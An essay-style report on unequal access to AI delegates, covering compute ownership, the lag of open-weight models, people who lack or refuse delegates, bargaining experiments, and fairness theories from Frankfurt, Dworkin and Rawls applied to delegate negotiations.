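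AI companies can use models they have not yet released. Mink, a journalist at The Rundown AI, points out that early access gives their staff time to learn how to work with a powerful model, and that large budgets let them apply what they learn at scale. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this advantage is worth. One hint comes from OpenAI, which asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months with the strongest agents. The median answer was 40%, but the question was hypothetical and concerned a research laboratory, where agents are unusually useful.

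Language is another barrier. Microsoft found in 2025 that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. AI models' weakness in those languages is a likely reason, though these countries may differ in other ways too. Better models seem to help. South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in AI use in early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to models improving in Asian languages.

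AI companies have good commercial reasons to improve their models' Korean and Japanese, but much weaker reasons to improve Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, or Māori. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for Māori because no commercial market exists. Poor language skills would hurt a delegate most when it is finding out what its principal wants. A tenant's delegate could negotiate in fluent English with the landlord's delegate after misunderstanding what the tenant wants.

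### Who owns the compute

The United States and China together host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a November 2025 Microsoft study reported by the Russian site ИноСМИ in *Разрыв особенно велик* (2026). This is only a rough guide to who owns AI compute, because it includes data centres that have little to do with AI and counts capacity by location, when an American company may well own a data centre in Norway or Malaysia.

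Compute ownership is also concentrated in a few companies, at least for the most demanding work. Sharp and colleagues note that only a few major technology firms can afford to train the largest models. Other people and companies rent compute or pay for a service that runs on it.

Renting compute works well as long as its owners compete for customers. A wealthy person in Lagos can hire the same model as a wealthy person in Boston, and neither needs to own a chip. But the owners decide whom to serve first when compute is short, and the governments of the countries where they operate can overrule them. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* draws on research by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, who divide the world into a "Compute North" that has the advanced chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent them. The essay argues that countries in the first group have an unfair advantage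 in setting prices, laws and policies.

### Forces that widen the gap

Companies have a commercial reason to sell delegates in tiers. Sharp and colleagues expect them to offer basic delegates cheaply to attract users and to charge more for better planning, greater reliability and more tools. Individuals and small organisations may also be unable to afford many delegates. Sharp and colleagues think broad access to basic delegates is likely, along with lasting inequality in the most valuable uses.

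Longer tasks also cost more, and the cost often grows faster than the length. Before each new step, a delegate usually rereads the record of its work so far. If each step adds a thousand words, it reads 55,000 words in total over a 10-step task and about 5 million over a 100-step task, which is about ninety times as much. Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text that the model has already read, and a delegate can shorten its record by summarising it. Even so, a cheap plan that easily covers contesting a parking fine might run out halfway through a dispute involving 600 pages of medical records.

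Skill makes a difference even between people with the same model. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that firms in the top 10% for AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) per active user as typical firms, and that the gap was widening. More text doesn't necessarily mean better results, but the firms that pulled ahead had also done more to connect agents to their own data and tools, which a typical household doesn't know how to do. At OpenAI, the top 1% of daily users each regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*.

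Sharp and colleagues think technical skill will matter less as people become able to delegate complex tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT grew far faster in low- and middle-income countries than earlier, more technical AI tools did, which supports this view. But knowing what to ask for may be harder to learn. A tenant won't think of sending a delegate to recover her deposit unless she at least suspects that her landlord can't legally keep it for worn carpets.

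### Forces that narrow it

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. If that continued, AI use that costs $200 now would cost $20 in two years. Someone spending $20 would then have the delegate that a richer person had two years earlier, but the richer person would have a better one.

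Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, shorten the wait considerably. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

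The lag changes from week to week. Kimi was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day until the next open release. The lag at release has followed no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Forecasts that the lag would vanish have not come true. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in one popular index and projected that open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December, the same day as Raschka's calculation. Dborin doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

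The lag also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI found a lag in cyber skills about twice as long as Raschka's overall figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all of AI history by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was made. But they think recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

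Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it costs money. The largest ones are far too big for a home computer, and Sharp and colleagues note that compute and engineering skill then become the main limits, which favours organisations that have both. Most people would pay a company to run the model for them, which can still be much cheaper than using a leading closed model. Mozilla's September 2026 report listed an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a standard index at 30% of the price. People who want to run a model on their own computer have to wait longer. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on consumer hardware catch up with the strongest models within about a year.

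A person with her own copy of a model pays less, and nobody can take it away from her, the way Fable was withdrawn from its users in June. Nobody can quietly change how it behaves, either. For a delegate with access to her bank account, she might accept a model that is a few months behind in exchange for these protections.

### Why a lag of a few months can still matter

For a task with a fixed standard, a lag only delays the benefit. Anyone who can pay a company to run Kimi K3.1 Pro in December has a delegate about as capable as the best one on sale at the start of September. If a delegate of that quality can claim a tax refund correctly, a more capable one would not do it any better.

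In a negotiation, the gap between the two delegates matters more than how capable either one is. A tenant whose delegate is always three months behind her landlord's is always at a disadvantage, because each upgrade only brings her level with the version the landlord's company has just stopped using.

Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in the work they can do as delegates grows. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, a three-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open-weight one can handle tasks of about 8 hours. Four doublings later, the figures would be 192 hours and about 130, and the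 gap would have grown from about 4 hours to about 60. No experiment has tested whether being able to do longer tasks makes a delegate a better negotiator, but it would surely help in a dispute with hundreds of documents.

Mozilla also found that open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models'. If both rates held, open models would catch up within a year, but Dborin's trend line is a good reason not to count on that.

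If AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same length covers more progress. The Rundown AI reported that the evaluation group METR measured Anthropic's recent improvement at 1.9 times its historical rate. If the whole industry sped up that much, a three-month lag today would cover as much progress as a lag of nearly six months did before.

A delay also does more harm when an opportunity comes only once. An underpriced house goes to the first buyer whose delegate notices it, and a buyer whose delegate could have spotted it only months later gets nothing. Security is the clearest case. If a thief's model can find a flaw in a banking app six months before the customer's model can, the money may be gone before the customer's delegate catches up. But thieves who rely on open-weight models have the same lag. An approved bank that uses Mythos should find many flaws before they do, so limiting access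 to the strongest models can protect people who will never use them.

People can also pay for a strong delegate only when they need one. A tenant who renews her lease every two years could subscribe to a $200 plan just for the month of the negotiation, while a landlord with four hundred flats has to pay for a good delegate all year. If the better delegate lowers her rent by $10 a month, she saves $240 over the two years, which is $40 more than the plan cost. But she needs $200 to spare that month, and she has to decide before the negotiation that a better delegate would be worth paying for.

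## What happens to people who have no delegate?

Some people can't get a delegate because they are offline, can't pay for one or speak a language that AI models handle badly. Others, such as young children and people with advanced dementia, can't direct one, and still others don't want one. These groups need different kinds of help. Cheaper phone plans would help someone who is offline, but not a young child or someone who doesn't want a delegate because she thinks AI companies are dishonest.

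It can be hard to tell people who can't get a delegate from people who don't want one. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) compared people's reasons for declining AI for particular tasks. Cost was the main reason they declined it for looking up information, coding and work. They turned down AI companions mostly out of distrust, avoided asking AI for personal advice because they worried about their data, and preferred to do creative work themselves. So some people who decline a delegate today would accept a free one, but others still wouldn't.

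### How many people refuse

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 51% never used chatbots, rising to 77% among those aged 65 and over. Of the non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worried about how companies would use their personal information, and 45% doubted the answers. Only 29% gave not knowing how to use them as a major reason, so lessons would remove a major obstacle for about 15% of all adults.

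A delegate requires more trust than a chatbot because it acts on the user's behalf. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 1,442 Australian adults, in which 26% would consider using a personal AI agent and 51% would not. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. About 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, but only 7% would let it buy something. Among people over 55, 65% would not trust it with any of the tasks. Americans were somewhat more willing, with 40% ruling out all ten.

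Some people would refuse an AI delegate, while others would accept one that asks before acting. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reports that 34% of 2,000 British adults would give AI agents no control, while 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than a thousand people worldwide wanted AI systems to ask before acting when the stakes are high, even if this made the systems slower.

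In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, only one in ten consumers trusted AI agents to complete a purchase without approval, which is close to the Australian figure. This was despite 74% saying they trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*). The surveys mostly agree that people want help but want to make the final decision themselves. A delegate that waits for approval can lose a flat to one that doesn't, so cautious people will get only part of the benefit.

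Some people refuse to use AI on principle. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, reported in Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, 43% of those who never used the AI tools their employers offered were ethically opposed to using them, compared with 25% of those who used them occasionally. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that when scientists who write code gave ethical reasons for avoiding AI, they most often mentioned its environmental impact (25 comments) and the practices of AI companies (24). *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, found that better design or stronger safeguards would probably not change some participants' dislike of AI.

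Better products will therefore not reach everyone. But refusing a delegate is a free choice only if the consequences are bearable. A person who refuses to drive can manage in a town with good buses, but in a town without them she may have to give up her job or her principles.

### Who would instruct a delegate for someone who can't?

Many people who can't direct a delegate will soon be able to again. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make their own decisions when important medical choices came up, for example because of a stroke or delirium. In psychiatric wards, the average was 40% to 45%.

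The law already has several ways to help such people make decisions or to let others decide for them. Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the power to decide. Under a power of attorney, the person chooses in advance who will decide for them, usually without a court, as *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* explains. Under supported decision-making, the person keeps the decision, and trusted supporters help them get information, understand it and communicate a choice, which is then legally binding (Diller 2025, *Decision-Making Supports and Cognitive Decline*).

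The law has been moving towards helping people make their own decisions rather than having others decide for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and nearly 40 American states now recognise supported decision-making in legislation. In 2006, the World Health Organization accepted that others could decide for people who lacked capacity. By 2023, according to *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation*, its guidance presumed that everyone has legal capacity. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5365* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require courts to consider whether a supported decision-making agreement could replace guardianship.

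An AI delegate fits supported decision-making well. For a man with a learning disability, it could put a letter from the housing office into plain words, set out his two options and reply with the one he picks, so he would be its principal in the full sense.

Guardianship is harder because the delegate takes instructions from one person but should serve another. Suppose a son is his mother's guardian and will inherit her savings. If he asks for the cheapest care home, a delegate aligned with him will find it, while one aligned with her may object that she always wanted to live near her church. The usual rule for human proxies, which *It changes your mind* sets out in the context of dementia, is to follow the person's known wishes first. A delegate could apply the same rule, and after years of working for the mother it might know her wishes better than her son does.

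In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and Foong (2025) asked 15 people to train an AI proxy to speak for them about future medical care. The participants agreed with the proxy 86.7% of the time. This is encouraging, but the group was small and its members could still tell the proxy when it was wrong, which someone with advanced dementia can't do. The paper leaves open who would answer for the proxy's mistakes and when someone should switch it off.

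A delegate would also need to adjust whose instructions it follows. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) notes that in England and Wales, mental capacity depends on the particular decision and can come and go. A woman may be unable to decide whether to remortgage her house but able to decide how to spend the afternoon, so her delegate should take her instructions about the afternoon and someone else's about the house.

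Families may disagree about where to draw this line. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), carers wanted to control the agent because they felt ultimately responsible, while most of the older adults with memory problems wanted it to take an active part in decisions about their health. *Mind, machine, and the law*, which discusses devices that connect to the brain, argues that technology should strengthen disabled people's decisions, not shift control to guardians, and that disabled people should decide whether to use it at all. This is a good default while the person can express a view. But people may eventually lose the ability to take part in decisions, as Stewart (2025) points out in *Supported decision-making for people living with dementia in NSW*, and then someone else has to instruct the delegate.

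Parents would normally direct a young child's delegate, just as they make most other decisions for the child. This doesn't work when the parents are on opposite sides, as in a custody dispute where each parent has a delegate and the child has none. Courts sometimes appoint a separate person to speak for the child, and that person could also direct a delegate for the child.

Someone who depends on a carer may also go without a delegate because the carer objects to AI. Many people with dementia rely on a husband or wife in their seventies, the age group most likely to refuse AI. If the spouse won't have a delegate in the house, the person with dementia doesn't get one either.

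### How exclusion would work

People without delegates could be shut out even if nobody intends it. Suppose a medical practice spends $50,000 a year on staff to answer its phones. With 20,000 callers, each call costs $2.50. If delegates take over most of the bookings and only 1,000 people still call, each call costs $50, and the practice will be tempted to open the line for only an hour a day. Sharp and colleagues warn that people without agents could lose out in this way if public services start to design themselves around agents. Businesses have not yet made that change. Of the Australians in the October survey who own or work at a consumer business, only 34% would consider serving customers through a personal AI agent, compared with 48% in the United States.

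Queues and applications could change sooner, because only the applicants need delegates. Suppose each renter in a city applies for five flats a month, each flat gets 50 applications and landlords pick at random. Each renter then has about a 10% chance of getting a flat that month. If delegates let nearly everyone apply for 50 flats, each flat gets 500 applications. Renters with delegates still have about a 10% chance, but someone who applies for five by hand now has a 1% chance. Landlords would probably respond with filters. Asking applicants to view the flat in person would help renters without delegates, but charging an application fee would hurt those of them who are poor.

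Public consultations have the same weakness. Sharp and colleagues expect that well-funded groups could swamp them with agents. If 40 people write to a council by hand about a new road and 3,000 machine-written comments also arrive, the 40 letters become about 1% of the submissions. The letter writers lose little if officials judge each argument on its merits, but the officials will then need AI to sort the comments, and it may handle a rambling handwritten letter badly.

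Some offers would reach only people whose delegates are watching for them. Suppose an internet provider charges every customer $60 a month. If delegates negotiate a price of $50 for half of the customers, the provider can keep its revenue the same by charging the other half $70. People without delegates would then pay for their neighbours' discounts, unless a competitor offers them a better price and they notice it.

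Delegates can also help people who don't have them. If a supermarket has to charge everyone the same price, shoppers whose delegates compare prices force it to keep its prices low, and shoppers who never compare prices benefit too. This benefit largely depends on whether sellers can tell the two kinds of customer apart and charge them differently.

People without delegates are most exposed when others settle a shared matter by price, as with Krier's lorry and the residents of the street. If delegates speak for eight of ten households and accept $300 each, the other two get the fumes but no money. Nobody has asked what payment they would accept, and the lorry's owner may not know they exist.

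One option is to assign delegates to people who don't participate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which residents vote repeatedly on how to spend a public budget. Artificial delegates learned from residents' past votes and then cast votes for those who stayed away. The results were close to what full turnout would have produced, minorities got their way more regularly, and influence was more equal. But this was a simulation, and a newcomer would have no past votes for a delegate to learn from. Someone who refuses AI on principle may also object more to a machine voting on her behalf than to having no representation.

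### What happened when services moved online

Governments have already moved services to channels that some people can't use. In 2018, Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours of work, study or volunteering a month. In the first months, they could report only through a website. More than 18,000 people lost their insurance before a federal judge stopped the requirement in 2019. Benjamin Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that more than 95% of the people the requirement covered already met it or should have been exempt, and that a third had not heard of it.

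The website was one obstacle, but people who hadn't heard of the rule couldn't have complied by phone either. A good delegate would have solved both problems by noticing the rule and filing the report every month. But if everyone else had had one, officials might have seen far fewer failures and taken longer to notice that the scheme was hurting people who qualified.

Some countries guarantee an alternative for people who can't use online services. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2022 that the government may not require foreigners to apply for residence permits online unless it helps those who struggle and offers another way to apply to those who still can't manage. Denmark sends official letters to a digital mailbox by default, but people can apply to receive them on paper, for example because of a disability.

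Similar rules could keep a phone line or a counter open for people without delegates. They protect people who can't use the digital route more clearly than people who choose not to, and they bind public offices but not landlords or shops. They guarantee that a person can apply, but not that her application will arrive in time, so a paper form that is good enough for a pension won't help her get a flat that is let within an hour.

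### Experiments with people who have no delegate

Researchers have begun to test how people fare without delegates, mostly in small games. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players placed different private values on the colours, so trades could make everyone richer. Groups of AI models then played from the same starting positions. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain, the AI models 62%, and a program written specially for the game up to 80%.

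People and models never played each other, so the experiment can't show what happens to a person who faces delegates. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to offer many chips in return for few, while people favoured even swaps. A person might have done better on her own than with a delegate this generous. Both models were released in 2024 and are long out of date.

*Choose Your Agent* comes closer to answering the question. In the study, 243 people played the same kind of game with three types of AI help, one at a time. In one game, every player could hand any turn to a delegate running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nobody could see who had done so. About 35% of the players made all their own proposals. They gained an average of 21.8% of the greatest possible total each, compared with 20.1% for players who used the delegate and 17.9% for players in earlier all-human groups.

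People without delegates may have gained because others' delegates proposed better trades, a small-scale example of the supermarket effect. Accepted trades that people proposed by hand created 13% to 16% more value in games with delegates than in games with other AI help. But the evidence for a gain over the all-human groups is weak, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, or 16% after correcting for several comparisons.

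The players also chose whether to delegate, so the best bargainers may have preferred to play without a delegate. Players could not shut anyone out, since every offer went to both of the other players. In a market where delegates make private offers to each other, the benefit might disappear.

People may also treat someone without a delegate better than someone who has one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points, and at least two players had to agree on the split. Each group played ten rounds, one of which was chosen at random for payment. Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but all the players were people. In mixed groups, players labelled human earned £0.879 a round and those labelled AI earned £0.725, about 18% less. The estimated gap was £0.15 (95% confidence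 interval £0.11 to £0.19).

Most of this gap came from the "AI" players getting worse terms, and only 29% came from others leaving them out of deals. When people chose between a human and an "AI" opponent, their opening offers gave the human about 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The gap was £0.148 in groups that learned the AI was acting for a person and £0.160 in groups that thought it was independent. Knowing that the AI represented a person ought to have made people kinder, but the difference between the groups was too small to tell from chance.

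The label costs a person money even if her delegate bargains as well as she would. Real delegates may bargain better or worse than people, so the experiment doesn't show whether people should use one. The label also penalizes people who can negotiate only through a delegate, such as some disabled people.

### What people without delegates keep

Other people's goodwill protects those without a delegate only where people still make the decisions and can see who is human. In Godazgar and colleagues' groups, the human advantage was £0.223 when two of the three players had the human label, but £0.117 when two had the AI label. It may shrink further when real delegates replace the other players, since a landlord's delegate may not sympathize with a nervous tenant who phones in person. If delegates don't have to identify themselves, as in *Choose Your Agent*, no one can favour the humans because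 no one knows who they are.

People without a delegate still have some protection if they own property that others can't use without their consent. If a developer can't build without a widow's garden, it has to send someone to talk to her. Her savings are also safer than they look, because she can leave them in an index fund, though she will pay more than neighbours with delegates when she spends the money. People who own nothing don't have these protections.

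Legal rights protect people best when no one has to claim them. A ban on an unfair lease clause helps every tenant, including those who have never read their lease. A right to a refund within 30 days, by contrast, helps only people who know about it, keep the receipt and fill in the form. Companies may make that form harder once they expect delegates to fill it in.

People without a delegate have the same vote as everyone else, and for now there are many of them. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, and non-use is most common among older people, who vote the most. Even people who use AI want limits on it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in summer 2026 that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, yet 59% wanted strict regulation, including majorities in both parties. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision about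 a job, a loan or parole.

A majority like this could pass laws that keep counters open, require delegates to identify themselves and forbid charging people without delegates more. That majority will be harder to form once most voters have delegates and see the phone line as a waste of their taxes. Small children and many people with severe dementia don't vote, so they depend on others to ask for these laws.

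## How unequal may delegates be before the result is unfair?

Someone who can afford a good lawyer will probably get a better divorce settlement than someone who can't, and most societies put up with this. Sharp and colleagues ask whether the same norms should apply to gaps between AI delegates, or whether the power and scale of delegates call for a stricter standard of justice.

The norms for human advisers are stricter in some kinds of cases than in others. In many countries, a person accused of a serious crime gets a lawyer even if she can't pay, while a tenant suing for her deposit often has to represent herself. So even if we treated delegates like lawyers, we would still have to decide which of their tasks are more like a criminal trial and which are more like a deposit dispute.

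One argument against stricter limits is that they can do harm. Sharp and colleagues warn that capping the power of delegates could hold back innovation, and that forcing companies to share compute could take it away from large projects that benefit society. Heavy rules might also drive companies out of smaller countries, leaving people there without delegates. Another argument is about freedom, since a person who may hire a better accountant can reasonably ask why she may not hire a better delegate.

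The main reasons to be stricter are scale and speed. A brilliant lawyer can take on only so many cases, so most people never face her, but an insurer can use the same brilliant delegate in 50,000 disputes at once. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect that delegates may negotiate constantly and at great speed, much as trading programs now buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A loss of five cents on a deal is trivial, but a delegate that makes 200 such deals a day loses its principal about $3,650 a year. She may never notice, as the people with weaker delegates in Anthropic's market apparently didn't. The law may not help her either, because her delegate wasn't faulty, only weaker than the one it faced.

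There will never be enough brilliant lawyers for everyone, but AI delegates are easy to copy, so a company can run its best one for anyone who pays for the compute. Where that compute is cheap, unequal access to the best delegates comes mostly from what companies choose to charge, which makes it harder to defend than a shortage of good lawyers.

### Two neighbours and a drum kit

A baker goes to bed at seven in the evening, and her neighbour likes to play the drums after work. Their building bans evening drumming unless the neighbours agree to it, so their delegates negotiate. He could rent a rehearsal room for $80 a month and will pay up to that much to play at home. She is short of money and would put up with the noise for $50. If their delegates are equally good, they split the $30 surplus evenly and he pays $65. If his is stronger and takes 70% of the surplus, he pays $59.

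The baker loses $6 a month because her delegate is worse. Whether that is unfair depends on what we think people owe each other.

### Does she have enough?

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in his essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether some have more than others. In one example, ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. If they shared the food equally, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. By "enough" he means reasonable contentment, which can differ from person to person, according to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016).

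By this standard, the $59 deal is fair if the baker can still sleep and is reasonably content with her life. If she lies awake every night and can't cope at work, something is wrong even if the delegates were identical and she got the full $65. For Frankfurt, her delegate matters only because it affects how her life goes.

Requiring only that everyone have a good enough delegate works well when the delegate fills in forms. If it gets someone the benefits she is owed, she has no reason to care that another person's delegate is cleverer. The standard works less well in negotiations, where the gap between delegates matters more, so ensuring that everyone's delegate is good enough would also require monitoring the best ones.

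The same 2016 article identifies critical problems in Frankfurt's arguments for his view. Another problem is that his standard does not address inequality among people who have enough. If everyone in a town had enough, Frankfurt would not object to one rich resident's delegate winning every negotiation.

### Did they start with equal resources?

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, cared more about how people get what they have. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an empty island who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on it. The result is fair if it passes his "envy test", meaning nobody would swap their whole bundle for anyone else's. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality*, a set of course notes, calls this surprising because people usually blame markets for inequality, while Dworkin used one to define equality.

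Suppose the neighbours each get 100 tokens, however much money they have, to bid for control of the evenings and for the building's only parking space. The baker wins the evenings for 60 tokens and the drummer wins the parking space for 50, which leaves her with 40 tokens and him with 50. The division is fair if neither would trade what they have, including the leftover tokens, for what the other has.

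According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), Dworkin accepted inequality that comes from people's choices, such as investing money instead of spending it, but not inequality that comes from their natural endowments. By this standard, if the neighbours have equal incomes and he pays for a better delegate while she spends the money on holidays, her loss of $6 is fair. If she couldn't afford a better delegate because she was born with fewer advantages, the loss is unfair. We can't tell from the deal alone which of these is the case.

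Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, have adapted the auction to AI delegates. They would auction the shared resources that delegates use, such as compute, private datasets, specialised tools and priority for urgent tasks, rather than the delegates themselves. Every user would start with the same amount of a digital currency, and delegates would bid on their users' behalf, asking for approval before making large bids. Prices would rise for resources in high demand. Users could receive more currency periodically, so that the division kept up with their priorities. If the baker needed compute to contest a hospital bill and the drummer wanted it to remix a song, she could outbid him even if he earned five times as much.

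Equal budgets don't make unequal delegates equally effective, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger delegate may bid better, for example by noticing that compute is cheap at four in the morning, and may get more done with each hour it buys. The auction also ignores people who have no delegate or don't want one in the market. And a fair division can produce less total benefit than an unfair one, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

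The scheme would also have to limit exchange between its special currency and ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues think users might be able to trade one for the other, and they want regulation to stop such trades from defeating the special currency's purpose. If the baker could sell her tokens for cash, she might do so for the same reason she sold her quiet evenings, and the drummer would end up with both.

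Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood how auctions work and that auctions have no conceptual connection with freedom from envy. For instance, two people with identical bundles have no reason to swap, even if no auction was held. A company that auctioned delegates to people with equal budgets would therefore still need to show that the results were fair.

### Who owned the quiet?

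As with the factory and its chimney, the result depends on who starts with the right. If the building's rules allowed drumming, the baker would have to pay the drummer at least $80 a month to stop, which she can't afford. The table shows the result under each rule, with equally good delegates, for her and for a richer baker who would want at least $150 to accept the noise and would pay up to $100 to prevent it.

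| | Rules ban evening drumming | Rules allow evening drumming |
|---|---|---|
| Baker short of money | He drums and pays her $65 | He drums and pays nothing |
| Richer baker | He rents the room and nobody is paid | She pays him $90 and he stops |

The weaker delegate cost the poorer baker $6 a month, while the less favourable rule would cost her $65. Making the delegates equal would not reduce the larger sum. The table also shows that under either rule the richer baker sleeps and the poorer one doesn't, although they may need sleep equally badly. The bargaining puts the noise near the people who will accept it for the least money, and they are often the poorest.

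Krier calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", because it changes people's wealth and therefore what they can bid later. He adds that people tend to demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. A third baker might want $100 to give up her quiet evenings but pay only $60 for them. At a price of $70, she would have quiet evenings only if she had the right to begin with. Krier leaves open whether a delegate should correct this tendency or respect it. A delegate that corrected it by treating $60 as her true price would sell her evenings for $70.

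Banning the sale would protect the poorer baker's sleep but leave her $65 a month worse off, and she may need the money more. If her price is low only because she is poor, a higher income would help her more than a ban, since she could then refuse to sell.

### Money, votes and the fair value of politics

Settling noise disputes seems to require both of Krier's methods, equal votes and willingness to pay. Residents would vote on whether the building is quiet by default, and delegates would then bargain over exceptions.

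Both methods are flawed, because prices reflect how much money people have as well as how much they care, and equal votes reflect neither. If 25 of the building's 40 households enjoy music in the evening, they can outvote the baker, even though they would hardly mind going without it while it keeps her awake at night.

Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence either. The drummer's delegate might send each of the other households a message tailored to it, while the baker's delegate posts one clumsy notice in the hall. The political philosopher John Rawls addressed this problem by distinguishing a liberty from its worth, which is how useful it is to the person who has it. Rich and poor people may be equally free to travel, but the rich can do much more with that freedom. Rawls accepted such differences if the economy gave the worst-off more money and other all-purpose means than any alternative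 would. Sharp and colleagues suggest that delegates may become another of these means.

Rawls made an exception for political liberties, such as voting and standing for office. These must have "fair value", meaning that everyone has a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence political decisions, whatever their wealth. One reason is that politics has limited room, so people with more money can band together and crowd others out. Another is that politics sets the rules for everything else. *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) notes that Rawls never set out the full argument clearly. It also says he rejected welfare-state capitalism because it doesn't aim at fair value, so generous benefits alone would not have satisfied him.

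By Rawls's standard, then, the baker's loss of $6 could be fair if the wider economy served the worst-off as well as possible. Having a much better delegate than others in the campaign over the building's rule is harder to justify, at least if we treat the residents' vote as a small version of politics. Rawls rejected extending the guarantee of fair value to all liberties. He thought that making everyone's resources equal would be irrational, and that paying for whatever each person held most dear, such as a pilgrimage, would divide society.

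Rawls's line between politics and the rest of life would be harder to draw in Krier's world. Krier would keep basic property rights and contract law stable but leave rules about noise and parking open to negotiation. Noise limits, for example, would adjust automatically as new bids came in, so nobody would have to wait years for a council vote. Bidders would then decide matters that voters decide now, and Rawls's guarantee would cover less and less unless it also applied to the bidding. This seems a more serious problem for Krier's proposal than the price of any single deal.

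### Unfair compared with what?

Unequal delegates may still be better than what people have now. Without a delegate, the baker would have to knock on the drummer's door or complain to the landlord, which is easier for people who are confident, fluent and free in the afternoon. If she is shy and usually gives in, $59 is much better than nothing. Pattison and colleagues accept that weaker delegates lose predictably to stronger ones, but call it "an open question" whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities.

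This is a good reason not to ban delegates merely because they are unequal. But being better off than today is too weak a standard of fairness, because a stronger delegate could take nearly all of the surplus and still leave the baker slightly better off. We can also ask whether a fairer arrangement was available without much sacrifice.

To help settle the comparison with today, researchers could give delegates to some randomly chosen households, rich and poor, and see whether the gap between rich and poor in rents, refunds and bills grew or shrank compared with the gap among households without delegates. A trial couldn't show how large a gap is acceptable, and Sharp and colleagues suggest asking the public through citizens' assemblies.

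Pattison and colleagues also mention giving delegates credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. The neighbours could easily do this, or share one delegate as a mediator. It would be harder for a customer with a disputed claim, because her insurer would have to use a weaker delegate than it could afford, and it has little reason to do that unless the law requires it.

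## How could everyone be given a capable delegate?

Any plan to give everyone a delegate has to settle who pays for the delegates, who runs them, how good they must be and whom they obey. Most proposals cover only some of these points. Some would give people a delegate or the means to pay for one, while others would change the market so that the delegates on sale serve their users better.

### Public defenders, vouchers and compute credits

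Krier models his simplest idea on public defenders, the lawyers the state pays to represent people who can't afford their own. Governments or charities would give people on low incomes a baseline delegate. He compares this to paying for public roads, which help the whole economy, and expects the cost to fall towards zero as delegates get cheaper.

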